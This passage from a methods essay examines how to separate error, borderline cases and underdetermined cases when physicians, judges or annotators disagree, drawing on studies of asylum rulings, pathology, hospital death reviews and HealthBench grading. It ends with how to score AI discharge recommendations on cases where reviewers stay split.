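The first column uses Fischman's method. The physicians each called between 22 and 218 of the 319 outcomes adverse events, and their counts differed from the median of 132 by an average of 40, or 12.6 per cent of the outcomes. This would be the true error rate only if the physicians ranked the outcomes in the same order and differed only in their threshold for an adverse event.

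They didn't, so the second column gives higher figures. Forster and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.28 and a yes in 39.7 per cent of ratings, so two physicians disagreed on about 34 per cent of outcomes. For that much disagreement, an average of at least 21 per cent of physicians, or about six in 30, must have been in the minority on each outcome. The latent class model, which also assumes one right answer per outcome, implies an average error of about 26 per cent.

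The panel was unanimous on only seven outcomes, so the no-error reading makes the other 312 underdetermined. Few people would accept that. Of the 30 physicians, 28 called one of the 312 an adverse event, and the simplest explanation is that the other two missed something. The reading also becomes less believable as a panel grows. If every physician misjudges 2 per cent of clear cases, a panel of three will split on about 6 per cent of them, but a panel of 30 will split on about 45 per cent. A hospital that treated any dissent as evidence of an underdetermined case would find more such cases by adding reviewers.

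The other extreme, that every disagreement comes from error, is also uncomfortable because it means that physicians with standard training for the task were wrong at least a fifth of the time. The votes are consistent with anything in between, such as many borderline outcomes and a moderate number of mistakes.

### Is there always a right answer?

Philosophers of law disagree about where on the curve a court lies. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, even if judges sometimes miss it. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that New York's judges got at least 20 per cent of the asylum claims wrong, and more if an ideal judge's grant rate would have differed from the median judge's. H. L. A. Hart thought the law is clear and binding in most cases but occasionally doesn't determine an answer, so judges must use their discretion. On his view there are both errors and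 underdetermined cases, and someone has to estimate the proportions.

Sceptics about legal rules think judges have a great deal of discretion. In the extreme version of this view, associated with Oliver Wendell Holmes, the law is only a prediction of what courts will do, so no decision can be a legal error. A sceptic of this kind has to accept that at least 84 per cent of the asylum claims had no required result. Meyer (1996) notes that some theorists think there are no easy cases, because a lawyer can construct a valid argument on either side of even the clearest case.

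The same positions apply to the discharge of the pneumonia patient, where the hospital's rules require both safety at home and respect for his wishes. A follower of Dworkin would say that one ranking of these requirements makes better sense of the rules as a whole. On that view, the reviewers who chose the other ranking are mistaken, however carefully they read the notes. A follower of Hart would say that the rules permit both verdicts until the hospital ranks the requirements.

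In favor of Dworkin's position, reviewers who disagree usually argue as if there were an answer to find, and a split doesn't prove that there isn't one. But an evaluator who can't show what the answer is can't fairly mark a reviewer down for missing it. Hart's position therefore seems more workable for scoring reviewers, as long as the evaluator doesn't use it to excuse every dissent.

An extreme sceptic, who holds that no verdict can be wrong, has trouble explaining ordinary slips. A physician who read 88 per cent where the chart said 92 would withdraw the verdict on noticing the mistake. The sceptic could reply that the physician was wrong about the chart and not about the decision. That may save the theory, but the hospital still needs to correct the verdict.

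A case can also have an answer that no one can know. According to Meyer, the legal theorist Ken Kress distinguished such cases from those with no answer, and argued that only cases with no answer undermine the justification of law, while unknowable answers may just make it less predictable. Fischman's framework can accommodate either meaning of indeterminacy. In a hospital, better evidence might settle a question whose answer is unknown, such as whether the patient could have managed at home, but only a new criterion can settle one that the rules leave open.

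### Errors that everyone shares

All of these limits come from disagreement, so a mistake that every reviewer makes doesn't affect them. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who make the same wrong decision in every case. Inconsistency is zero and error is 100 per cent. Adding a third judge who is always right reduces average error to 67 per cent, but two judges picked at random then disagree two-thirds of the time. A hospital that judged its review process by agreement alone would conclude that adding such a reviewer had made the process worse.

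Similarly, a panel of physicians who all learned the same outdated treatment can unanimously approve decisions that the evidence available at the time should have ruled out.

Some legal scholars limit the problem by assuming that a verdict on which all or nearly all judges agree must be correct. The philosopher Brian Bix, whom Fischman cites, supports this by arguing that if the law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges is part of what makes it the law. The argument applies fairly well to medicine where the standard is what a group of peers would accept as good care, but not to whether a patient would have survived with different treatment, because physicians' opinions don't make that true or false.

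The limits also don't show which cases are underdetermined. Grant rates contain no information about individual cases. A panel's votes contain some, but one physician's mistake may cause a split, and a unanimous vote may be luck, as with the 100 borderline discharges on which three physicians happened to agree. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Fischman points out that even infinitely many decisions would give only a range of possible values.

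### Separating leniency from inconsistency

If two judges grant the same share of cases, they might grant exactly the same ones, so the lowest possible disagreement between them is zero. Norris's two-stage model gives a definite estimate for such pairs, but it needs assumptions that Fischman avoids. It assumes that each claim has one strength, that judges perceive this strength with normally distributed errors, and that strengths follow a particular skewed distribution, with many weak claims and a few strong ones.

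The estimate also depends heavily on whether judges make their errors independently. Norris assumes that they do in estimating that equally strict judges disagree on 13 per cent of claims. Without that assumption, the data show only that such judges disagree on at least 3.6 per cent of claims, and that one would reject at least 15 per cent of the claims the other approves, compared with 58 per cent if errors are independent.

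Even the higher figure isn't an error rate. Judges on Canada's Federal Court consider both whether the original decision-maker followed a fair procedure and whether the decision was reasonable in substance, and it isn't clear how much weight they should give each. If a claimant has a strong procedural case and a weak substantive one, one judge may always reject the claim while another always approves it. Both may be within the law, but the model counts their disagreement as inconsistency. The model also defines a claim's strength as an average across judges, so a mistake they all share becomes part of that strength.

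Norris tried to find out how much of the inconsistency comes from lasting differences of this kind. If some judges share an outlook, certain pairs should agree more often than the model predicts. Norris found no significant sign of this, and so attributes most of the inconsistency to errors of observation. But the test would miss a judge whose outlook nobody else on the court shares.

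## Repeating the rating, adding information and discussing the case

A judge whose outlook nobody else shares can look the same as an erratic judge in one round of votes. If both decide the same case again, the first will usually repeat the verdict, but the second often won't. An evaluator can also give reviewers a fact they lacked or have them discuss the case. The five explanations of a split vote predict different results for these three tests.

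| Why reviewers split | The same reviewer rates the case again | Reviewers receive a missing fact | Two separate groups discuss the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or misreading | Verdict often changes | Split mostly remains | Both groups find the mistake and reach the same verdict |
| Different stringency | Verdict stays the same | Split mostly remains | Each group compromises, and the result depends on who is in it |
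| Missing information | Verdict usually stays the same, because the reviewer makes the same assumption | Split disappears | Members discover that they assumed different things |
| Borderline case | Verdict often changes | Split disappears if the fact moves the case away from the cut-off | Each group agrees fairly easily, but the groups may reach opposite verdicts |
| Underdetermined case | Verdict stays the same | Split remains | Split remains, or the groups settle it in opposite ways |

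No single test separates all five. For instance, repeating the rating can't distinguish a slip from a close call, because the verdict may change in both cases.

### Rating the same case twice

To run a repeat, the evaluator mixes some old cases in with new ones months later and hides the earlier ratings. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers disagree with each other. Suppose physicians disagree with their colleagues on 30 per cent of cases and with their own earlier verdicts on 12 per cent. An exact copy of a physician would also disagree with the original on 12 per cent of cases, so 12 of the 30 points, or 40 per cent of the disagreement, is occasion noise. The rest comes from stable differences between physicians. If physicians remember and repeat their earlier verdicts, the stable part will look larger than it is.

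In a 2017 study by Jackson and others, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, 49 US pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. The last column below shows each pathologist's disagreement with themselves divided by the disagreement between pathologists.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agrees, months apart | Different pathologists agree | Share of disagreement that is occasion noise |
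|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% | 82% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |

The last column is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of the disagreement in every category is occasion noise. If all the pathologists had the same stable standard, disagreement over atypia would fall only from 57 to 47 per cent. Atypia borders harmless tissue on one side and early cancer on the other, so close calls are the most likely reason pathologists so often changed their minds about it. The 8 per cent of invasive cancer readings that changed may include more slips, although some invasive cancers are also hard to recognise.

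The opposite pattern appears in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar pairs of AI answers were on a five-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can account for how far apart two grades are. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. This suggests that each annotator had a fairly stable idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but that the idea differed between annotators.

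Agreement within one point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random picks from a five-point scale are within one point of each other 52 per cent of the time. A change of one point can also reverse a verdict if it crosses the cut-off. An evaluator comparing agreement between one person's repeat ratings with agreement between different people's ratings should calculate the same statistic for both.

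Few researchers have raters repeat their ratings. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported doing so. They suggest that when a task is subjective, consistency over time may be a better sign of a good annotator than agreement with others. Judging reviewers by consistency would protect those who hold unusual but defensible views. But a reviewer who ticks "acceptable" every time without reading is also consistent, so the evaluator also needs cases with clear answers to catch such reviewers.

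If a reviewer changes their verdict on a blind repeat, the evaluator can show them both verdicts, with the reasons they gave, and ask which they stand by. A reviewer who had misread the chart should reject one verdict, while a reviewer who found the case close may say that both were fair. This adapts the second look that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, in which annotators didn't label the sentences afresh. That method alone can't reveal occasion noise, because someone can find an old reason sensible and still choose a different label if they start again.

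### One committee and fifty deaths

Repeats are also rare in reviews of hospital deaths. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a hospital committee in Maastricht judge 50 deaths for a second time. Nurses screen the records of everyone who dies at the hospital. If they find a warning sign, a specialist in the relevant field reads the record and presents it to the committee. At least four members meet to discuss the case, and the committee decides whether medical care harmed the patient and, if so, whether the harm was potentially preventable. For the study, the researchers drew records at random from 2013 to 2015 and hid the earlier verdicts.

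The committee gave the same answer about harm in 41 of the 50 cases, with a kappa of 0.64. For preventability, it gave the same answer in 15 of 23 cases, with a kappa of only 0.32. The researchers then separated the records that the same specialist presented both times from those with a new presenter.

| Committee's question | Kappa with the same presenter | Kappa with a different presenter |
|---|---|---|
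| Did care harm the patient? | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Was the harm preventable? | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Changing the presenter made little difference on the first question. On the second, the committee's new verdicts agreed with its old ones barely more often than would be expected by chance.

Klein and colleagues report a raw agreement of only 57 per cent alongside the kappa of 0.64. One of these figures must be wrong, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and so can't exceed raw agreement. The rest of the data show that the 57 per cent is the mistake. The different-presenter group accounts for 11 of the 23 preventability verdicts and 5 of the 15 agreements. That leaves 10 agreements in 12 verdicts for the same-presenter group, or 83 per cent, and these counts give a kappa of 0.64.

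The comparison is therefore between 10 agreements out of 12 and 5 out of 11. If the presenter made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 per cent of the time. Because the researchers didn't assign presenters at random, the two sets of records may also have differed in difficulty. The result is a reason to investigate the presenter's influence, but it doesn't prove the presenter had any.

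If the effect is real, it could have two causes. Presenters decide which parts of a long record the committee hears about, so a new presenter may bring different facts. Or presenters may have their own standards for what counts as preventable, and their colleagues may defer to them. A hospital could separate the two by giving the committee the same written summary each time and changing only the presenter.

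Seven of the eight changed verdicts went from preventable to not preventable. If the changes were random slips, equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur only about 7 per cent of the time. The committee may have become more lenient between the two rounds, which would be a change in its cut-off rather than carelessness. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of preventability. The definition they used counted harm as preventable if "in retrospect" certain measures could have prevented it, which leaves a lot of room for hindsight.

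### Supplying a missing fact

An evaluator can find out whether anyone measured the pneumonia patient's oxygen while he walked, tell all five reviewers, and ask them to rate the discharge again to see whether their ratings converge.

Convergence doesn't prove that the missing fact caused the split, though, because a dramatic enough fact can settle almost any case. If the five reviewers learned that the man's saturation had fallen to 80 per cent when staff walked him down the corridor, they would probably all condemn the discharge, even if they had split only because a resting saturation of 92 per cent was a close call.

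Asking for conditional verdicts first is better. Each reviewer rates the discharge twice, once assuming that staff did the walking test and it was normal, and once assuming that nobody did it. If all five agree under each assumption, the missing fact caused the whole disagreement. If they still split under both, something else divides them. This method also works when nobody can recover the fact, and it keeps reviewers from learning anything that the ward physician couldn't have known.

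The largest body of evidence on missing information comes from HealthBench, a collection of AI answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases, each consisting of one AI answer and one written criterion that the physician marks as met or not met. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in the grades and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, which left 81.8 per cent unexplained. Differences in stringency between physicians therefore mattered little. When the researchers dropped the votes of the seven physicians whose grading was most unusual, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

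The 81.8 per cent of variation left unexplained includes more than disagreement between physicians. The statistical model had no term for the individual answer, so when two physicians agree that an answer is bad, that also counts as unexplained variation. Physicians marked 77 per cent of cases as met, so two grades picked at random from the whole collection would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35 per cent of the time. Two grades of the same case differed about 22 per cent of the time. This gives a kappa of (35 − 22)/35, or roughly 0.38, so about 62 per cent of the variation is between physicians grading the same case. Of the remaining 38 per cent, most of what the criterion doesn't explain presumably reflects real differences between answers.

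The researchers tested the effect of missing information using labels that other physicians had agreed on for the questions behind 8,526 of the cases.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing or phrasing ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

A separate set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3 per cent of cases where the question lacked enough context and on 25.8 per cent of those where it had enough.

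Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that closing information gaps could reduce disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity has no effect on it. The first claim is plausible, but nobody supplied the missing information and asked the physicians to grade again. Questions with gaps may also differ from others in other ways. A vague question invites criteria such as whether the answer asked for more context, and physicians disagreed on 30 per cent of cases in that group of criteria, more than in any other. If those criteria are harder to apply, a fuller question might reduce disagreement less than the table suggests.

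The second half may not carry over to reviews of decision quality. Physicians can agree that an AI answer should admit uncertainty, but a reviewer of the pneumonia discharge has to say whether sending the man home was reasonable, and reviewers could easily disagree about that if his recovery was genuinely uncertain.

Another limitation is that exactly two physicians graded 94.1 per cent of the cases, so most splits are one against one. Ten more physicians might divide evenly on such a case, or nine of them might side with the same colleague, and the data can't show which would happen. An evaluator would treat these two situations very differently.

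The inverted U in these data partly survived the leave-one-out check, but it has better support at the high end than at the low end. Physicians split on only 1.9 per cent of cases for answers that nearly everyone passed, compared with 38.5 per cent in the lowest group, where answers passed less than half the time. HealthBench therefore shows agreement on good answers more clearly than on bad ones, much as the death reviews show agreement mainly on unpreventable deaths.

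Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeat grades, so they could only guess how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. They suggest 20 to 40 per cent of the unexplained part, based on the pathologists' 53 per cent agreement with themselves. But the 53 per cent is for atypia, the hardest category, and the pathologists were far more consistent on the other three. On the other hand, occasion noise made up most of the pathologists' disagreement in all four categories. The researchers rightly say the priority is to have physicians grade the same cases again in a different session.

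A few researchers have measured the effect of adding information. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure in which raters judge every item, and the evaluator uses their answers to estimate how much of the uncertainty about each item comes from ambiguity and how much from disagreement between raters. Ambiguous items then get more context, and raters discuss the items they disagree on. The researchers tested this on ratings of word-pair similarity and online comment toxicity. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2 and 11.2 per cent, respectively.

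The gains are useful but moderate, and most of the uncertainty remained. Anyone who copies the procedure should leave some equally uncertain cases alone for comparison, because cases picked for their extreme scores usually look less extreme at the next measurement, even if nothing is done to them.

### Agreement between people who have talked

When two reviewers disagree, discussing the case reliably brings them to agreement, but other reviewers may not share their conclusion.

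Klein and colleagues cite an experiment that Hofer and others published in 2000. Thirteen physicians wrote 741 reviews of 95 records of hospital patients who had suffered a severe adverse event involving an abnormal laboratory result, such as a dangerously low potassium level. They rated each record independently, then met in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies, discussed their differences of opinion and rated the record again. Because different pairs discussed the same records, the researchers could compare physicians who had talked to each other with physicians who hadn't.

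| Reliability | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of care, within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, across pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whether care caused the event, within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the event, across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Discussion raised agreement within pairs but hardly raised it across pairs. If discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, every pair would have moved towards the same answer, and agreement across pairs would have risen too. Partners probably persuaded each other or compromised, and different pairs settled on different answers. Hofer and colleagues called the improvement illusory.

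The partners agreed more with each other than with outsiders even before they discussed a record (0.35 against 0.14 for quality of care). The researchers attribute this to people who work together learning each other's standards. An organisation with one long-standing pair of reviewers could therefore report good agreement for years without knowing that a second pair would reach different verdicts.

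A simple calculation shows how little the discussion achieved. If partners agree with each other at a level $w$ and with members of other pairs at a level $r$, and all ratings have a similar spread, the average of a pair's two ratings has a reliability across pairs of

$$\frac{2r}{1 + w}$$

For quality of care, the reliability is 2 × 0.14/1.35 = 0.21 for the average of the two independent ratings and 2 × 0.17/1.58 = 0.22 after discussion. A hospital could therefore have got almost the same reliability without the discussion.

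Klein and colleagues noted that the Maastricht committee's kappa for harm, 0.64, was higher than the experiment's 0.40, and that the same members had discussed each case both times. That may be why the committee did better. Its kappa shows that one committee can repeat its own verdicts, which is useful for a hospital that wants consistency, but another committee might still disagree with them.

### What discussion can settle

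Discussion can help because people overlook things that a colleague can point out. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, found that it can make answers more accurate as well as more alike. They gave online workers two tasks, which were to decide whether a product review was sarcastic and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The second task had written guidelines, so it usually had a correct answer. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms. Each worker then answered again privately and could also choose "irresolvable".

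For the sentences with a known answer, accuracy rose significantly after discussion. It didn't rise detectably for workers who only looked at the sentence again or also saw how the others had voted. These comparison groups were small, with 24 and 26 workers, but the results suggest that the arguments improved accuracy. In groups that began two to one, the majority's answer was about as likely to fail as to prevail, so workers didn't simply follow the larger side.

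The online workers' gain in accuracy is compatible with the physicians' illusory gain because the two groups had different tasks. The online workers could appeal to a rule and look for a fact in the sentence. The physicians judged the quality of care by their own standards, so a persuasive partner could change a verdict without correcting an error.

Workers said what they thought had caused each disagreement. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree are more likely to call a case subjective. The link is therefore weaker evidence than if they had given them before it.

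When members blamed missing context for a disagreement, the groups that went on to agree were more likely to choose the right answer. This may be because the guidelines told workers not to infer anything the sentence didn't state, and a discussion could remind them of that rule. Before discussion, 49 per cent of workers on this task expected missing context to cause disagreement, and afterwards 24 per cent blamed it. A hospital could similarly tell reviewers how to treat gaps in the notes, such as whether to assume that staff did a routine check that nobody recorded.

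Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied 36 sleep technologists in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. The technologists worked in 12 panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's overnight recording in 30-second windows, choosing one of five stages of sleep or wakefulness. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. They then took turns reviewing these windows. They could see each other's votes and reasons, but not identities, and had to cite a rule from the field's guidelines for every decision. After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputed windows (37 per cent) were still unresolved, and full agreement had risen from 56 to 84 per cent of all windows.

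Only some causes of disagreement faded during the discussion. Technologists who had displayed the signals at different scales disagreed more at first, but the difference in scale didn't predict whether a disagreement would last. Its effect was like that of missing information, since people who see the same picture have one less reason to disagree. Differences in work experience predicted both initial and persistent disagreements.

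The strongest predictor of a persistent split was that some panel members had cited a particular feature of the signal, such as slow brain waves, and others hadn't. The researchers regard this as a sign of ambiguity in the guidelines. However, the link arises partly because technologists had to cite a rule supporting the stage they chose, and the rules for different stages refer to different features. Panel members who still disagree about the stage will therefore usually cite different features, whatever the reason. The citations are more useful for locating a dispute than for explaining it. If two technologists disagree about whether slow waves are present, the definition may be vague, or the waves may be close to a well-defined limit.

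Each recording went to only one panel, so the study can't show whether a second panel would have reached the same agreements. There is some indirect evidence that the panels weren't just following their most persuasive members. Discussion significantly reduced the share of sleep classed as REM, the stage associated with vivid dreams, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.5 per cent to a rise of 1.4 per cent. If the panels had simply followed those members, the changes should have gone about equally in both directions. The panels may have been correcting a common mistake, although a form that makes everybody cite the same rules could also push them all in the same direction.

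An evaluator who wants to use discussion as a test should therefore send the same case to two groups that have no contact. If both find that a reviewer misread the oxygen reading, the original split came from an error. If one group agrees that the discharge was poor and the other agrees that it was acceptable, the case is probably borderline or underdetermined. If there is no budget for a second group, the evaluator should at least record each reviewer's independent rating before the discussion, because nobody can reconstruct those ratings afterwards.

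Raters can also discuss the criteria instead of the verdict. In *Judgment Sieve*, raters explain to one another which criteria they used and then write a guideline to resolve similar disagreements in future. For the pneumonia patient, they might propose a ranking of safety and the patient's wishes. The hospital would still have to approve it, and reviewers who took no part in the discussion would have to apply it to new cases. If those reviewers agreed with one another, the guideline would have worked for people who hadn't helped write it.

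### Asking whether the border felt blurred

The easiest new evidence to collect is the reviewer's own impression of how close the decision was. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tested such impressions on four tasks from education research, including rating the grammar of language learners' sentences and judging how far a teacher built on a pupil's remark. Two graduate students labelled 40 items for each task. They then ranked the tasks by how blurred the boundary between neighbouring categories had felt and how hard it had been to distinguish categories further apart.

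The researchers compared the rankings with the students' errors, meaning departures from the labels already in the data. They called errors of one step on the scale "boundary ambiguity" and errors of two or more steps "conceptual misidentification". The two students ranked the tasks identically, and the tasks that felt more blurred had a larger share of one-step errors. Tasks whose categories seemed hard to tell apart altogether had more of the larger errors.

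With only four tasks and two students, the match could be partly luck. A short scale will also seem to have more boundary ambiguity, even if the raters guess, because two-thirds of all possible errors on a three-point scale are off by one step, compared with one-third on a six-point scale.

Xu and colleagues also used the students' errors to divide the errors of AI models into a part due to the task and a part due to the model. If people make one-step errors at a rate $H$ and the model makes them at a rate $M$, they attribute this much of the model's error to the task:

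$$\frac{H}{H + M} \times M$$

If both rates are 20 per cent, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task. Because it uses only the totals, it gives the same result whether the model failed on the items that confused the students or on completely different ones. Errors on items that people find easy are the model's own, and an item-by-item comparison would reveal them.

The researchers found that the task's part differed by less than 1 per cent between an older and a newer AI model, and took this as support for their method. But the formula tends to produce that result. If people's error rate is 10 per cent and the model's falls from 30 to 20 per cent, the task's part falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 per cent. The students' rankings are better evidence that people can sense blurred borders, because they don't depend on the formula.

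The rankings describe whole tasks, but an evaluator needs to know about particular cases. After each verdict, reviewers could say whether they would expect a competent colleague to agree. Online workers in a study by Schaekermann and colleagues did something similar. On the task with written guidelines, their predictions of disagreement were 61 per cent accurate, on a measure where guessing scores 50. On the sarcasm task, they did no better than guessing. In fewer than 1 per cent of their predictions, they expected most people to disagree with them.

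Reviewers can therefore give some warning that a case is close, but they rarely suspect that they are in the minority. A physician with an unusual and settled view of the pneumonia discharge would probably report that the case was clear. A blind repeat rating would show that the view is stable, and a written reason would show whether it rests on a criterion the hospital accepts.

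## Scoring AI decisions when reviewers stay split

Suppose a hospital is testing an AI system that recommends whether to discharge patients, and five physicians judge 100 of its recommendations. They should see the information the system had at the time and nothing more. They will split on some of the recommendations, and the evaluator should find out which splits last before scoring any of them. These steps work best in this order:

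1. Plant clear cases on both sides of the cut-off and see who gets them wrong.
2. Have each physician judge some cases again, blind, after a few months.
3. Supply missing facts or, if nobody can recover them, ask for a verdict under each assumption.
4. Align the cut-offs with worked examples, then collect new independent verdicts.
5. Call the splits that remain persistent.

Planted cases come first because a careless reviewer distorts every later step. A physician who answers at random on one case in ten will get about 5 per cent of clear cases wrong. Over 40 planted cases, that physician has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one mistake and a 60 per cent chance of making two or more. If the cases lie three spreads from the cut-off, an attentive physician has a 5 per cent chance of making one mistake and almost no chance of making two. One mistake calls for a second look, and two call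 for retraining. If several physicians miss the same planted case, it probably wasn't as clear as its author thought.

The evaluator supplies missing facts before aligning cut-offs because a physician who fills gaps in the notes with pessimistic guesses looks harsh. Aligning the cut-offs first would train that physician to correct a harshness that isn't there. The evaluator then needs new verdicts after the alignment because physicians who discuss a record in pairs come to agree with each other but hardly more with anyone else.

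AI models that act as judges should go through the same checks. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that these models score the same item inconsistently across runs. Repeating a test is easy because a model doesn't remember the previous run. But a model will usually repeat its verdict, however close the case is, if the evaluator turns off the randomness in its answers, so rewording the instructions is a better test.

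### Matching the remedy to the source

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of bad labels, each with its own remedies. The last column of the table below applies them to the discharge reviews.

| Source | What is wrong | Suggested remedies | In a discharge review |
|---|---|---|---|
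| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators | A physician reads the wrong day's oxygen level |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't contain enough information | Improve the instructions or the categories | The form doesn't define "safe at home" |
| Impossibility | The data don't contain enough information | Process the data again or drop items | The notes don't mention a walking test |
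| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories | Physicians rank safety and the patient's wishes differently |
| Identity | The annotator is the wrong kind of person, or not a person | Remove annotators | An AI model answers for patients whose preferences the hospital wants to know |

The list has no place for a borderline case, in which the instructions, the notes and the reviewers may all be fine.

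Some of the remedies also have drawbacks. Dropping cases with missing information removes the decisions in which a careful AI system would have asked for more information. Tighter instructions can lead raters to agree on something other than what the review was meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount the case of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their annotators to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

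Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who faced a similar choice when coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team coded whole exchanges instead of sentences because this made agreement easier. But a stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times in one exchange was then counted only once, although repetition probably affects a jury.

Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement about observable facts, such as the length of a video, as noise to remove. They would keep disagreement about questions that depend on people's own beliefs, such as what counts as sexist language, because it shows how views differ. Questions that written guidelines can mostly define fall in between. Kraus and Kroll add that some disagreement about subjective questions is still noise, and recommend practice rounds and small pilots to find its causes.

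A review of one discharge decision can involve all three kinds of question. The oxygen reading is an observable fact, guidelines can mostly define a stable patient, and how to weigh safety against the patient's wishes depends on values. The evaluator should therefore identify which question the physicians disagree about instead of classifying the whole task as objective or subjective.

### Six ways to record a persistent split

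Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues needed a single label per item for the next step of their work, even though they believed some items were truly ambiguous. An evaluator has options besides a single label, but each has a drawback.

| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One verdict that is easy to use | The size of the minority and its reasons |
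| Consensus after discussion | Corrected misreadings and an agreed reason | The independent votes |
| Full distribution of votes | The number of reviewers on each side | The reasons, unless the evaluator stores them too |
| Set of acceptable verdicts | Which verdicts a competent reviewer could defend | How many reviewers favoured each one |
| "Underdetermined" label | The fact that the criteria don't settle the case | A verdict to act on or score against |
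| Return to the author of the criterion | A chance to settle later cases of the same kind | Time, and the original votes if the new ruling overwrites them |

A majority vote needs at least three reviewers, and most of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had only two.

Estimating the full distribution of reviewers' judgments on a case takes many more than five reviewers. If three of five physicians fault a recommendation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such physicians who would fault it runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. A distribution based on five votes is therefore less informative than it looks, although averaging over many cases helps.

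A set of acceptable verdicts requires a rule for which verdicts to include. One reviewer's vote is not enough, because it may be a slip. It would be reasonable to include a verdict if at least two reviewers who did well on the planted cases gave it, kept to it on a blind repeat, and based it on something in the criteria.

The "underdetermined" label should not cover borderline cases. For those, the evaluator can record how close the case was and perhaps ask more physicians.

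An underdetermined case should go to whoever wrote the criterion or someone with equal authority, and their ruling should apply only to later cases. If an AI system followed one permissible reading in March and the hospital chose the other in June, reviewers should not mark down the March decision, because the system could not have known about the ruling.

The safest record contains each reviewer's independent grade and reason. An evaluator can later use it to compute a majority, a distribution or a set of acceptable verdicts, but can't recover the individual grades from a stored majority.

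### Two systems and a hundred decisions

The way split cases are scored can determine which AI system ranks higher. Suppose two systems decide the same 100 cases, and reviewers agree on the right verdict in 70 and stay split on 30. System A matches 66 of the clear verdicts and sides with the majority in 15 of the split cases. System B matches 60 clear verdicts and 27 majorities. System B scores higher, 87 to 81, if the majority verdict counts as correct in split cases, but System A scores higher, 66 to 60, if only the clear cases count.

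| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority on every decision | **81** | 87 |
| Accept either verdict on split decisions | 96 | 90 |
| Leave split decisions out | 94% | 86% |
| Credit equal to the share of reviewers who agree, if all splits are 3–2 | 81 | 77.4 |
| Credit equal to the share of reviewers who agree, if all splits are 4–1 | 81 | 82.2 |

Majority scoring ranks B first because B's 12 extra matches on split decisions outweigh its six extra mistakes on clear ones. Accepting either verdict on split decisions ranks A first. It also gives both systems 30 points whatever they decide, so a score of 96 under this rule isn't equivalent to 96 on a test in which every question has an answer.

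Crediting a system with the share of reviewers who agree with it falls between the two. A always scores 81, because it sides with the majority on half of the split decisions and with the minority on the other half. B scores more as the majorities get larger, and overtakes A when they average more than 75 per cent of the panel. The ranking therefore depends on whether the splits are mostly 3–2 or mostly 4–1, which a majority label doesn't record.

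B's 27 matches out of 30 are not luck, because tossing a coin would do as well only about four times in a million. In a borderline case, matching the majority may show good judgment, because the majority's view is some evidence of which side of the cut-off the decision lies on. In an underdetermined case, a match shows only that B shares the outlook of most of this panel, and another hospital's panel might lean the other way. The evaluator should therefore score borderline and underdetermined decisions separately.

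For most purposes, two figures are better than one. The hospital could report each system's accuracy on the 70 clear decisions, 66 correct against 60, and then describe which way each system leans on the rest. The gap in accuracy may be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good and made their mistakes on different decisions, a gap at least this large would still occur about 18 per cent of the time.

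A system can also reason badly about a split case and still give an acceptable verdict. If it recommends sending the pneumonia patient home without noticing that he lives alone, physicians can fault the reasoning even though some would have discharged him too. Evaluators who accept either verdict should still ask reviewers to grade the reasoning.

### How single labels change the choice of an automated judge

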